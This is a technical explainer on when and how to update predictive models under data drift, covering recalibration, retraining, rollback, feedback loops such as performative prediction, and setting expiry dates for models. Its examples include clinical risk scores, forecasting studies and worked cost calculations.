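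## Updating a model, and when updating makes it worse

When a monitor raises an alarm, the model's owner has to decide how much to change. The table lists the main options from the smallest change to the largest.

| Response | What it requires | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | A few hundred recent cases with outcomes | Probabilities that are all too high, too low or too extreme |
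| Reweighting old data | Recent features, but no recent outcomes | Covariate shift, if the model is too simple to fit all cases well |
| Retraining | Often thousands of recent cases with outcomes | Concept drift that changes how much each feature matters |
| Rollback | A stored earlier version | A faulty update, or a return of old conditions |
| A simple rule or human judgement | Little or no data | Sudden changes that no available model fits |

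### Recalibration

T-MACS is a model that emergency doctors in Greater Manchester use for patients with chest pain. It estimates the probability of a heart attack from seven features, such as sweating and the level of troponin in the blood. Patients with a probability below 2% can usually go home. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, set out a plan to compare several ways of updating it. The simplest is

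new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Analysts estimate a and b from recent outcomes and leave the rest of the model alone. The number a raises or lowers every patient's odds by the same factor. In 2011, for example, EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 7.6% when 2.8% of patients died. Setting b = 1 and a = −1.05 would multiply every patient's odds by 0.35, which would close most of this gap. A predicted risk of 20% would become 8%. The number b corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, a prediction of 90% becomes 85% and one of 10% becomes 15%.

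Recalibration suits label shift in a diagnostic model and concept drift that changes everyone's odds by a similar factor, as better surgery seems to have done. It leaves the ranking of patients unchanged (as long as b is positive), but it can change what happens to them. A T-MACS patient with a troponin level of 10 and none of the other warning signs has a predicted risk of 2.03%. Lowering everyone's odds by a tenth would reduce this to 1.83%, and the patient could go home.

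The main advantage of recalibration is that it needs little data. Reynard and colleagues planned their sample partly by a rule that requires ten heart attacks per variable, and 6.9% of the first 1,033 T-MACS patients had a heart attack. By this crude rule, estimating a and b would take about 290 patients, and re-estimating all seven weights would take about 1,000. A version with more variables would need at least 2,464.

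Analysts can also combine old and new data. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for diseases with improving survival. The method estimates the weights from all available years, then adjusts the overall level of predicted survival using only recent patients.

### Reweighting old data

If only the mix of cases has changed, the old outcomes are still valid, but the old data contains the cases in the wrong proportions. Analysts can correct this by giving each old case the weight

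w(x) = new P(x) / old P(x)

and fitting the model again. Suppose 10% of a courier firm's old deliveries were long trips and 40% of its new ones are. Each old long trip then gets a weight of 4 and each short trip a weight of 0.67. The firm can do this on the first day of a new contract, before it knows whether any of the new parcels arrived late.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. With these weights, 1,000 old deliveries provide about as much information as 500 deliveries in the right proportions. If the firm had never made a long trip, no weight would help. A flexible model that already fits both kinds of trip well also gains little. If a closed bridge has made the same trips slower, reweighting fits the model more closely to outdated outcomes.

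A similar method sometimes works under concept drift, if some old cases resemble the new conditions. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* reports that models of electricity demand did better under a stay-at-home order when they were trained only on pre-pandemic weekends. Their average error over ten weeks was 3.85% to 4.13%, compared with 5.32% for the benchmark. The same method failed for Obst and colleagues in France, where lockdown days resembled Saturdays in their daily pattern of demand but not in their total demand.

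### Retraining

Retraining is the standard remedy for concept drift because it can correct the weights themselves, but the owner must decide how much old data to keep. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five years is calibrated to the middle of the period, so it is already two and a half years out of date when it is first used.

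One solution is to give old cases less weight over time. Reynard and colleagues plan to test a Bayesian version of T-MACS that treats its current weights as a starting estimate and adjusts them after each new patient. Before each adjustment, it divides the variance of the old estimate by a "forgetting factor" slightly below 1, which makes the old estimate count for less. With a factor of 0.999, a patient's influence falls by half after about 700 newer patients. Patient representatives wanted people to oversee the updates at first, so the researchers plan to make them quarterly for the first year.

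There is little evidence that elaborate updates beat simple ones. Reynard and colleagues cite a study of EuroSCORE by Siregar and colleagues, in which many methods improved the model by similar amounts, although the Bayesian approach may do better in small samples. They also cite a study of prostate cancer models, in which several methods did about equally well and a random forest did much worse.

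QRISK, which British doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke, is already updated every year, and its developers have also added new features over time. EuroSCORE's second version, by contrast, came about 13 years after its first. Jenkins and colleagues argue for continual updating, but they don't measure how much the yearly updates have improved QRISK's accuracy, so its schedule is better evidence that regular updates are feasible than that they are worth the effort.

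Continual updating also makes testing harder. If the model changes after every patient, each version makes only one prediction before the next one replaces it. Jenkins and colleagues therefore suggest testing the updating procedure instead of each version, by predicting each new case before using its outcome to update the model.

### Rollback, simple rules and human judgement

A rollback restores an earlier version of the model. It doesn't adapt the model to new conditions, so it is mainly useful for undoing a bad update, such as one that used corrupted data. It can also help when old conditions return, as when the shop needs its December model again.

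In a sudden crisis, there may be no suitable earlier version of the model to restore. In 2020, retailers turned to moving averages, and the University of Michigan's hospital went back to relying on its staff to spot sepsis. *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* (Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on when a simpler rule is better. It compares forecasts of monthly patient numbers at four emergency departments. The table shows the average percentage error at the three departments for adults.

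| Method | Before COVID-19 | February 2020 to February 2022 | Next 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without seasons | 5.0% | 13.0% | 5.6% |
| Excel's seasonal forecast | 2.2% | 16.7% | 4.3% |
| Holt-Winters, 12 months of data | 2.4% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| Holt-Winters, 24 months of data | 2.6% | 8.9% | 4.0% |

Excel's seasonal method was the most accurate before the pandemic and the least accurate during it, when even smoothing without seasons did better. But the Holt-Winters method, which also allows for seasons and trends, beat both during the pandemic, so simplicity alone doesn't explain why the non-seasonal method did better than Excel's.

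### Retrain, alert or roll back

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, turn some of these choices into a fixed procedure. It retrains a model only if three conditions hold:

1. A detector has signalled drift.
2. Outcomes are known for at least 70% of the cases in the planned training window.
3. The model's accuracy has fallen by at least a set amount, such as five percentage points.

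If there are signs of drift but one of the conditions isn't met, the procedure alerts a person and keeps the old model running. After retraining, it tests the new model in two stages. The new model first handles a fifth of the cases until 300 of them have known outcomes, and then handles all cases until another 600 do. The old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. If the new model does clearly worse than the old one, does worse than always guessing the most common outcome, or receives corrupted inputs, the procedure rolls it back and normally blocks retraining for a while.

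Sadeghian and colleagues compared this policy with six others on 13 sequences of data, including electricity prices, flight delays and sensor readings of insects. All the data were real, but five of the sequences had artificial changes added. Each policy gained one point per correct prediction and lost points for every retraining, alert and rollback.

The researchers had expected their procedure to win in most settings, but it didn't. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, frequent retraining did best almost everywhere. The procedure beat three alternatives at once (retraining on a schedule, retraining at every alarm, and never retraining) on only four of the 13 datasets, and only when retraining was given certain weights relative to wrong predictions. On one of them, for example, a retraining had to count as more than about 41 and less than about 1,013 wrong predictions.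 Below that range, it was better to retrain more often, and above it, to leave the model alone. Three of the four datasets had artificial changes.

The rollback step did no better. When Sadeghian and colleagues removed the two-stage test, and with it rollback, the score at the low price rose on 11 of the 13 datasets. The test had rejected many new models that would have been improvements. They also subtly corrupted some of the flight data, the kind of fault rollback is meant for. On this data, the full procedure was right about 56% of the time, while retraining at every alarm was right about 61%. A policy that retrains often can soon replace a bad model with a better one, so it has less need for rollback.

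These results don't mean that hospitals should drop their safety tests, because in the experiment every error counted the same and a bad model could do only limited harm before the next retraining. The procedure did avoid needless retraining. Before the artificial change in the five altered datasets, it retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the alarm-driven policy. Some of those early retrainings, however, may have been responses to real drift.

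The procedure is also slow. When outcomes arrive 800 cases late, one cycle of retraining and testing takes about 6,400 cases. If conditions change again within that time, the new model is out of date before it has passed its tests. Even with immediate outcomes, a cycle would take almost 4,000 cases. A courier firm with 10,000 parcels a day would handle that many in less than half a day, but a hospital with 600 heart operations a year would need more than six years.

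### Too little new data, or data from a temporary period

Just after a sudden change, there are few new cases to learn from. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* had data up to December 2022, which included only one post-pandemic year. The researchers considered this too little for retraining, so they ran the old models unchanged, and the errors grew considerably.

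When data is scarce, a small correction to the old model can be better than a new model. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* describes the mobility-based correction that improved New York's electricity forecasts as a linear formula fitted to the old model's errors, which needs very few observations from the new period.

By the time there is enough data to refit a model to new conditions, those conditions may have passed. *Daily surgery caseload prediction* reports a hospital's errors in forecasting the number of operations in the first half of 2020: 12% in January, 9% in February, 21% in March, 59% in April, 17% in May and 10% in June. By April, a lockdown and restrictions on elective surgery had sharply reduced demand. A model refitted mainly to April data would probably have predicted far too few operations in June, when the old patterns held again.

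The forecasts that Napoli and colleagues studied come closest to a real test of this problem, because they always used the latest 12 or 24 months of data. In March 2022, both windows contained only pandemic months. Across all four departments, the average error was 3.88% before the pandemic, 15.21% during it and 6.45% in the 14 months afterwards. The pandemic data may explain why the errors stayed high, but patient numbers may also have become harder to predict. Napoli and colleagues didn't compare the forecasts with those from a model fitted only to the years before 2020, so their study can't separate the two explanations.

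An owner can try to keep temporary conditions separate from the rest of the model. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* adds a variable that is 1 in any week with a lockdown and 0 otherwise. In principle, this variable absorbs the effect of the lockdown and leaves the other weights unchanged. In France it reduced the average error, but another version of the model still did better, even though the researchers set the lockdown variable using dates they knew in hindsight.

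Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, tested continuous updating through two lockdowns in Melbourne. They forecast electricity use in 13 groups of buildings, comparing models frozen after three months of training with models that adjusted their weights slightly after every hourly reading. The frozen models performed poorly during the lockdowns, while the updated models were more accurate during lockdowns than before them, perhaps because half-empty offices use power more regularly.

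The comparison is somewhat unfair to the frozen models. Ten of the 13 datasets start in January, so those models had learned mostly from an Australian summer and would have had trouble with the winter anyway. Updating a neural network's weights can also overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To reduce it, Prabowo and colleagues used a network designed to retain older patterns, and they report that it did better than ordinary updating. At the one site they plot, electricity use did not fully return to its old level after the first lockdown, so going back to the old model would not have been ideal either.

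### New errors on cases the old version got right

An update can improve a model's overall accuracy and still cause new errors. Suppose a hospital compares two versions on 600 patients. The new version corrects the old one's errors on 40 patients but makes new errors on 30 others. Its accuracy is 1.7 percentage points higher, but one patient in 20 now gets a wrong prediction instead of a right one.

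Sadeghian and colleagues use exactly these two groups to decide whether to accept a new model, because the other patients provide no information about which version is better. Their rule requires

(newly right − newly wrong) / √(newly right + newly wrong) ≥ 1

In the example, this is 10/√70, or 1.2, so the new version passes. The rule counts a new error as no worse than an old one. New errors may well be worse for doctors who use the model every day, because these doctors have learned when to distrust the old version but not the new one. If the 30 patients are mostly from one group, such as people with diabetes, the update has made the model worse for that group. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that decisions based only on overall accuracy can harm some groups, and suggest adding conditions for each group.

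Chance also plays a large part in which version is chosen. Sadeghian and colleagues ran their procedure 30 times on the electricity price data, changing only which cases went to the new model in the first stage of testing. A few hundred test cases determined which model would make the next several thousand predictions, so final accuracy fell into three distinct clusters, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

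Frequent updates also make predictions harder to compare over time. Jenkins and colleagues note that a patient whose health hasn't changed can receive a different risk estimate after an update. They also say that continual updating may be unsuitable for audits that compare hospitals, because these audits need a common standard.

### When a model changes its own data

The most serious failure happens when people act on a prediction and change the outcomes that the next version of the model learns from. Suppose a hospital gives an intensive treatment to every patient whose predicted risk of death is at least 30%. Its model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 similar patients would die without this treatment. The hospital treats all 100, and the treatment saves 20 of the 40.

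In the records, the predicted risk is now 40% and the actual mortality is 20%. An analyst who doesn't account for the treatment concludes that the model overpredicts and recalibrates it with a = −0.98 and b = 1. The new prediction is 20%, which is below the threshold, so the next 100 patients don't get the treatment and 40 of them die. Now the model seems to underpredict, and another recalibration restores the original model.

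| Version | Predicted risk | Treated? | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| After the first recalibration | 20% | No | 40 |
| After the second recalibration | 40% | Yes | 20 |

If this continues, an average of 30 patients per 100 die, compared with 20 if the hospital had never updated the model. Each recalibration was correct by the usual statistical standard. The mistake was letting the target change from the risk without treatment to the risk under whatever treatment the previous version had led to.

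If better surgery is the main explanation, EuroSCORE overpredicted deaths for a different reason. Surgeons gave better care to everyone, whatever their score, and would have continued to do so after a recalibration, so lower predictions were right. A graph of predicted and actual deaths looks the same in both situations, so the hospital has to know whether its treatment depends on the score.

Monitoring doesn't solve this problem by itself. Jenkins and colleagues cite Lenert and colleagues' warning that unmonitored models can become hazardous because using them changes the data. They propose continuous testing on new cases as a possible solution but say it needs more research. In the example above, such testing would have detected the "overprediction" and pointed to the harmful repair.

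A better approach is to record the treatment and estimate the risk with and without it. But if the hospital treats every high-risk patient, it has no recent data on what happens to untreated ones. It could use an earlier randomized trial instead. If the trial showed that treatment halves mortality, 20 deaths among 100 treated patients imply that about 40 would have died without it, and the original model needs no change. This correction is valid only if the treatment still works as well as it did in the trial.

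Reynard and colleagues expect T-MACS to suffer from feedback too, because using the model changes both the mix of patients and the link between their features and the outcome.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that change their own outcomes. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with weights θ. Repeated retraining then means choosing

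θₜ₊₁ = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data that its own use produces gives back the same model. A stable model does not always exist. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, much as the hospital alternates between 40% and 20%.

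Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. If the weights change by some amount, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that amount. The number γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its lowest point, so a high γ means the best weights are clearly determined. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data change. Under this condition, each retraining reduces the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion.

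For a single predicted probability and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The hospital's threshold violates this condition because moving the prediction from just below 30% to just above changes mortality by 20 percentage points.

Now suppose that doctors have no threshold and treat patients more intensively when their predicted risk is higher. For each percentage point of predicted risk, treatment lowers mortality by half a point, so ε is 0.5. A prediction of 40% still leads to 20 deaths per 100 patients. Repeated retraining then produces predictions of 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, eventually converging to 26.7%. At that point, 26.7% of patients die, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

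| Predicted risk | Deaths per 100 patients | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7% (stable) | 26.7 | 0.196 |
| 32.5% (lowest error) | 23.8 | 0.189 |
| 40% (original) | 20.0 | 0.200 |

The original model has the highest error of the three, but the fewest patients die with it. The prediction with the lowest error differs from the stable one because treatment also makes outcomes more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close when the data depends only weakly on the model. Their theory is about prediction error, but a hospital cares more about survival.

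Feedback can also work in the opposite direction. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 5% of a group would default at the lowest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. With retraining, the prediction settles at 10%, which matches the actual default rate. Half of those defaults happen only because of the higher interest rate, but the bank would find nothing wrong if it checked its prediction errors.

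Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions about γ, β and ε doesn't hold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that even a convergent process reaches the stable point exactly only after infinitely many rounds. Few owners know how strongly their model affects their data, so they can rarely check these assumptions in advance.

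*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if the owner refits the model to the accumulated data and then chooses at random among the past versions, this mixture becomes stable, however the data reacts. In the hospital with the 30% threshold, refitting to all past patients would bring the prediction close to 30%, sometimes just above and sometimes just below. A random choice among these versions would treat about half of the patients, and about 30 in 100 would die, which is no better than under the alternation it replaces.

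### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from Google searches, missed the H1N1 pandemic and later overestimated flu. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it was accurate at first but by 2013 was predicting twice as much flu as there was. Google tried several times to repair it before quietly ending it in 2015.

Google has released few details, so the exact causes remain unknown. CSET's explanation is that people's search habits changed, partly because of news coverage and partly because Google had changed its own product. For example, a search engine that suggests flu-related searches will record more of them, even if no more people are ill. The same number of searches then corresponds to fewer flu cases than before, which is concept drift caused by the model's owner.

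This feedback is looser than the hospital's, because the changes to the search engine may have had nothing to do with the flu estimates. But it creates a similar problem for anyone who updates the model. Halving every estimate would have corrected the error in 2013, but only until the next change to the search engine or alarming news story. Google had an advantage over outside researchers because it knew when it had changed its product and could have checked for a jump in flu searches on those dates.

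CSET describes a stronger form of feedback in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Governments kept introducing measures that changed how many people fell ill and how many got tested, so both the outcome and the models' input data kept changing. An influential model from the University of Washington was repeatedly wrong. Most of the models that worked predicted only five days ahead, probably because a new measure takes longer than that to affect the number of deaths.

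## How an expiry date could be set and enforced

Retraining costs money and sometimes makes a model worse, so owners have good reason not to retrain too often. But leaving a model unchanged for years can be even worse, as happened with EuroSCORE. An expiry date settles the timing in advance. The best date depends on how much renewal costs, how fast losses grow as the model ages, and how soon outcomes arrive. It also matters whether anyone can enforce the date.

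### Four things called expiry

People use the word "expiry" for at least four arrangements, often without saying which one they mean.

| Arrangement | What happens on the date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory date | Users see a warning, but the model keeps running | "Best If Used By" on food |
| Revalidation deadline | The owner must test the model on recent data, then keep or replace it | A yearly review of a credit model |
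| Hard stop | The model makes no more predictions | A transcription service that rejects requests for an old model |
| Vendor's retirement | The vendor withdraws an old version, however accurate it still is | Microsoft's custom speech models |

It would make sense for a model's expiry date to show whether it concerns quality or safety, since an outdated film recommender is a nuisance but an outdated sepsis model can harm patients. Food labels in California now make this distinction. According to Fortune (2026), a law that took effect on 1 July 2026 requires manufacturers to use "Best If Used By" for quality and "Use By" for safety. The law also made California the first American state to ban "sell by" dates, which mainly help shops manage their stock.

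Microsoft's *Custom speech model lifecycle* describes a working retirement scheme. Customers adapt one of Microsoft's general speech-recognition models, or "base models", to their own vocabulary and can use the result for two years after the end of the quarter in which they made it. In Microsoft's example, a model from 22 May 2022 expires on 15 July 2024. Microsoft's stated reason for expiry is the arrival of better base models, so every customer gets between 24 and 27 months, however quickly their vocabulary changes. For custom text models, Microsoft sets separate expiry dates for training and deployment.

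### The food-label proposal

VentureBeat reports a proposal, inspired by food labels, for models that stop making predictions on a set date. An expired model could notify its developer or trigger retraining automatically, and someone would then investigate why it had become stale. Notifying the developer is safer, because automatic retraining could repeat the mistake of the hospital that recalibrated its model to outcomes the model itself had changed.

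Abishek Kumar, a PhD student at the University of Helsinki, told VentureBeat that an expiry date could be a failsafe against people keeping models and data they should have deleted. This purpose is different from preventing drift, and a model's accuracy doesn't help in choosing a date for it, because an accurate model can still contain information from someone who has withdrawn their consent.

Andre Fu, an undergraduate researcher at the University of Toronto, asked why the model's creator should set the expiry date, what factors the creator would consider and how anyone could standardize the process. The article doesn't answer these questions, but simple calculations with made-up amounts help with the second.

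### The cheapest lifetime

Let R be the cost of a renewal that produces a fully up-to-date model. As the model ages, it causes losses that a new one would avoid. If these excess losses grow by c every month, they are ct a month at age t and add up to cT²/2 over a lifetime of T months. Adding the cost of the renewal and dividing by T gives

average cost per month = R/T + cT/2

A longer lifetime makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative, −R/T² + c/2, to zero gives the cheapest lifetime:

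T = √(2R/c)

For example, if a firm makes 1,000 predictions a month, each error costs it £100, and the error rate rises by one percentage point a month, then c is £1,000. If a renewal costs £20,000, the best lifetime is √40 months, or about 6.3 months.

| Lifetime | Renewals, per month | Excess losses, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £6,667 | £1,500 | £8,167 |
| 6.3 months | £3,162 | £3,162 | £6,325 |
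| 12 months | £1,667 | £6,000 | £7,667 |
| 24 months | £833 | £12,000 | £12,833 |

An approximate date is good enough. A lifetime twice or half as long as the best one costs only 25% more, and an owner would have to misjudge c by a factor of four to be that far off. The best lifetime does depend on the number of predictions. A firm with the same model and drift but ten times as many predictions would have a c of £10,000 and a best lifetime of two months.

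The formula is less useful when losses don't grow steadily. For example, users of the neural network that was accurate for a year before its error suddenly rose couldn't have estimated c during that year. An owner also has to compare the old model with a new one to estimate c.

The formula also assumes that each renewal produces a new model. A revalidation that leaves the old model in use costs money without reducing the losses. If a model ages predictably, its owner may do better to retrain it without testing it first. Testing is more useful when the owner doesn't know whether the model has aged.

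### How much old data to use

The people VentureBeat interviewed disagreed about old data. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, a researcher at Meta, said datasets should expire to stay relevant, while Bhuwan Dhingra, a computer scientist at Duke University, said more data typically leads to better models. Both can be right, depending on how much data the owner already has. If the owner trains a model on the w most recent cases, its error above that of the best available rule is roughly

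√(d/w) + wΔ

The first term is the error from having too little data, and the second is the error from using outdated data. Δ is the drift per case, the most that any rule's error rate can change from one case to the next.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the family can fit whatever their yes-or-no outcomes. For rules that compare a weighted sum of ten features with a threshold, d is 11.

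Each additional case lowers the first term by about ½√d/w^(3/2) and raises the second by Δ. The best w is where the two changes cancel out:

w = (d/4Δ²)^(1/3)

If the firm's error can drift by one percentage point over 1,000 cases, Δ is 0.00001, and the best w is about 3,000 cases, or three months of data.

| Cases used | Error from too little data | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.8% | 0.5% | 15.3% |
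| 3,000 | 6.1% | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| 20,000 | 2.3% | 20.0% | 22.3% |

Adding older data therefore helps at first and then hurts. The percentages are only illustrative, because the formula leaves out constants and assumes the worst kind of drift. The formula is more useful for showing how the best w changes with d and Δ. If eight times as many cases arrive each month, the drift per case is an eighth as large, so the best w is four times as large but covers half as much time.

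The theory behind the formula dates to Helmbold and Long (1991). By 1998, Long had shown that the lowest achievable error grows in proportion to (dΔ)^(1/3). In practice, nobody knows Δ in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a method that doesn't need it. The method compares the latest r cases with the latest 2r, starting with r = 1. As long as every rule in the family has nearly the same error rate on both sets, it doubles r. Once any rule's error rates differ by too much, it stops and uses the latest r cases.

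Mazzetto and Upfal prove that their method's error is at most a constant factor worse than if someone who knew the drift had chosen the best r. The constant is large, since their proof multiplies the error from limited data by 21. The method also has to compare the error rates of all the rules in the family at once, which can be hard for complicated models. Their work is closer to a proof that an owner can choose the amount of data without knowing the drift than to a ready-made tool.

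### How fast data loses value

In *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues measured how training data loses value with age. They trained small language models on Reddit posts from different periods between 2006 and 2018, tested each one on posts from other periods, and calculated how much text from the test period would have produced an equally good model. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was only as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

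Valavi and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that an unlimited supply of old data can be worth less than a limited amount of recent data. A new company with enough recent data can therefore beat an established one with a huge archive. Giving old data less weight is better in principle than deleting it, but the right weights change as the company grows. They conclude that a company should retrain more often as its flow of new data increases, which agrees with both formulas above.

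How quickly data ages depends heavily on its subject. Valavi and colleagues' *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) gives the half-life of data from individual Reddit forums, the time until a dataset is worth half as much as current data.

| Forum | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| Hockey | 2.8 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Technology | 12.8 |
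| Relationships | 67 |
| History | 169 |

Reddit has existed only since 2005, so the longest half-lives are extrapolations. The half-lives also come from smooth curves, which don't show sudden changes. Political posts from 2012 lost most of their value in 2015, as the 2016 American presidential election approached, so a politics model trained on them and set to expire after 4.6 years would have been out of date well before its expiry date.

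A model can remain useful past the half-life of its data, because halving the data usually makes predictions only a little worse. In the Reddit experiment, the models' loss was about 4, and a difference of 0.1 in loss corresponded to roughly 50 megabytes of text. So the 100 megabytes could lose half their value while the loss rose by only 2% or 3%.

### Dates, monitors and sudden shocks

The lifetime formula also works for random sudden shocks. Suppose a shock arrives once every four years on average and adds £48,000 a month to the firm's losses until the next renewal. The expected monthly excess loss then grows by £48,000/48, or £1,000, with every month since the last renewal, so the best lifetime is again 6.3 months and the average cost is £6,325 a month. A shock is equally likely at any point between renewals, so the outdated model stays in use for T/2, or 3.2 months, on average.

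The firm pays for seven or eight renewals for every shock, so most of them achieve nothing. With a monitor, it would renew the model only after an alarm. If the monitor takes a month to detect a shock, the average cost is (£48,000 + £20,000)/48, or about £1,400 a month, plus the cost of running the monitor and any false alarms. The expiry date leaves the firm exposed for less time if the monitor takes more than 3.2 months to detect a shock, but it is cheaper only if the monitor takes almost six months or longer.

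Delays that long are common when outcomes arrive late. The lender that waits a year to learn who has defaulted would need almost 13 months to detect a shock from completed loans. A yearly expiry date would come sooner, six months after the shock on average, but all the loans with known outcomes on that date would be from before the shock. Retraining on them would produce another outdated model, and the existing model would pass revalidation. The first expiry date with any known outcomes for loans made after the shock would come 18 months after it on average.

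Renewal helps only if there is data from after the shock. The earlier date would be useful to the lender only if the lender could respond in a way that doesn't depend on completed loans, such as by making smaller loans, checking early missed payments or no longer using the model.

An expiry date is more likely to help when outcomes arrive quickly but are few. The hospital with 600 heart operations a year might need 6 to 15 months to detect a rise in errors. If it recalibrated the model every year, it would do so six months after a change on average, using about 300 operations performed since then, without having to detect the change first.

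The World Magnetic Model has both an expiry date and an error limit. Navigation systems use it to work out how far a compass needle points from true north at a given place and time. NOAA's *World Magnetic Model Out-of-Cycle Release* explains that a new version normally appears every five years. The 2015 version didn't last that long, because the Arctic magnetic field changed faster than expected. *Out-of-Cycle Update of the US/UK World Magnetic Model for 2015-2020* (Chulliat, Brown and colleagues, 2019) reports that scientists predicted in early 2018 that the model's error would exceed the permitted one degree by the end of that year or early 2019. They released a replacement in early 2019, although the next regular version wasn't due until the end of the year.

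The scientists could do this because they can measure the magnetic field without waiting years for outcomes. They kept the five-year cycle afterwards. The British Geological Survey's *World Magnetic Model* page lists the current version, released in December 2024, as valid until late 2029.

### Retraining schedules tested on data

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compared fixed schedules with more flexible ones. They define the total cost of a schedule as

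α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. For the firm that makes 1,000 predictions a month, α is £20,000/£100,000, or 0.2.

They prove that the best schedule over N periods has at most N − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the largest difference in error rate between one period's model and the next period's. With L = 0.01, this is below 1 for N up to 5, so the firm shouldn't retrain if it needs the model for only five months. The limit can be higher than the best number of retrainings. With these numbers, even the best-timed retraining would save less than it costs over seven months.

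Their own method trains and tests a few early models and uses the results to forecast the accuracy of future ones. It retrains if a pessimistic estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without. They tested it on five real datasets, including flight delays and wildlife photographs, and two artificial ones. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, its total cost was 2% to 19% lower than that of a fixed schedule using the interval that had worked best on earlier data.

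The simpler method of retraining whenever ADWIN raised an alarm also cost less than the schedule on six of the seven datasets, though never by more than 6%. On the flight data, it cost about 10% more. The alarms don't depend on the cost of retraining, so they become a poor guide when that cost is high.

On the electricity price data, the fixed schedule retrained once whether retraining was cheap or expensive. With hindsight, the best choice was to retrain five or six times when it was cheap and never when it was expensive. In the cheap case, that choice gave an average accuracy of 83%, compared with 69% for the schedule and 75% for the forecasting method, which retrained two or three times.

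On the flight data, an earlier method called CARA did slightly better than the forecasts. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes how CARA weighs the cost of retraining against a "staleness cost", the cost of keeping an old model. The staleness cost rises only if drift affects the cases people ask the model about. For example, a courier firm has no reason to retrain its model just because it is outdated for a town where the firm has no customers.

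Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, looked at both how well a model performs and how steady its performance is. They used a dataset of 1.35 million loans and tested models on each year from 2010 to 2018. They counted each recalibration as 1 unit of cost and each retraining as 5. Under their selective policy, they first measured how much the features had changed, then checked discrimination and calibration to decide what to do. "Volatility" in the table is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

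| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Selective updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The selective policy achieved about 60% of the gain in AUROC from yearly retraining for about a quarter of the cost. This result is probably too favorable. Rahman and Tabassum chose the policy's thresholds using data from the whole period, which a lender in 2010 wouldn't have had, and they assumed that each year's defaults were known in time for the next decision. The confidence intervals for volatility also overlap. The stated cost is puzzling, because one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7, not 12. The other 5 may be for the initial training, but then the policy without updates should have cost 5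 as well.

Low volatility is also a questionable goal, since a model that performs equally badly every year has no volatility. A version of the selective policy with one fewer recalibration had almost the same AUROC and a lower calibration error, 0.026, but Rahman and Tabassum preferred the other version because it was less volatile. Volatility is a problem when a lender must get new approval thresholds signed off after every change, but most lenders would probably still rather have accurate probabilities.

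The study didn't test less frequent retraining, which is its main gap for anyone choosing an expiry date. Retraining every three years would have cost 15, close to the selective policy's 12. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the selective policy did well because of its timing or because yearly retraining was too frequent.

### Who sets the date

The owner usually knows best what a renewal costs and how many predictions the model makes. A vendor with many customers may know more about how fast the model loses accuracy, but it can't choose one date that suits both a small clinic and a large hospital.

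The owner also has a reason to choose a late date if other people bear some of the losses. Suppose the firm pays only a quarter of the cost of its errors and its customers pay the rest. For the firm, c is then £250 instead of £1,000, so its best lifetime is 12.6 months instead of 6.3. This makes the total cost to the firm and its customers 25% higher than necessary. A vendor might be biased towards an early date if it earns money from each renewal or wants to stop supporting old versions.

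### Control through an API, a licence or the model itself

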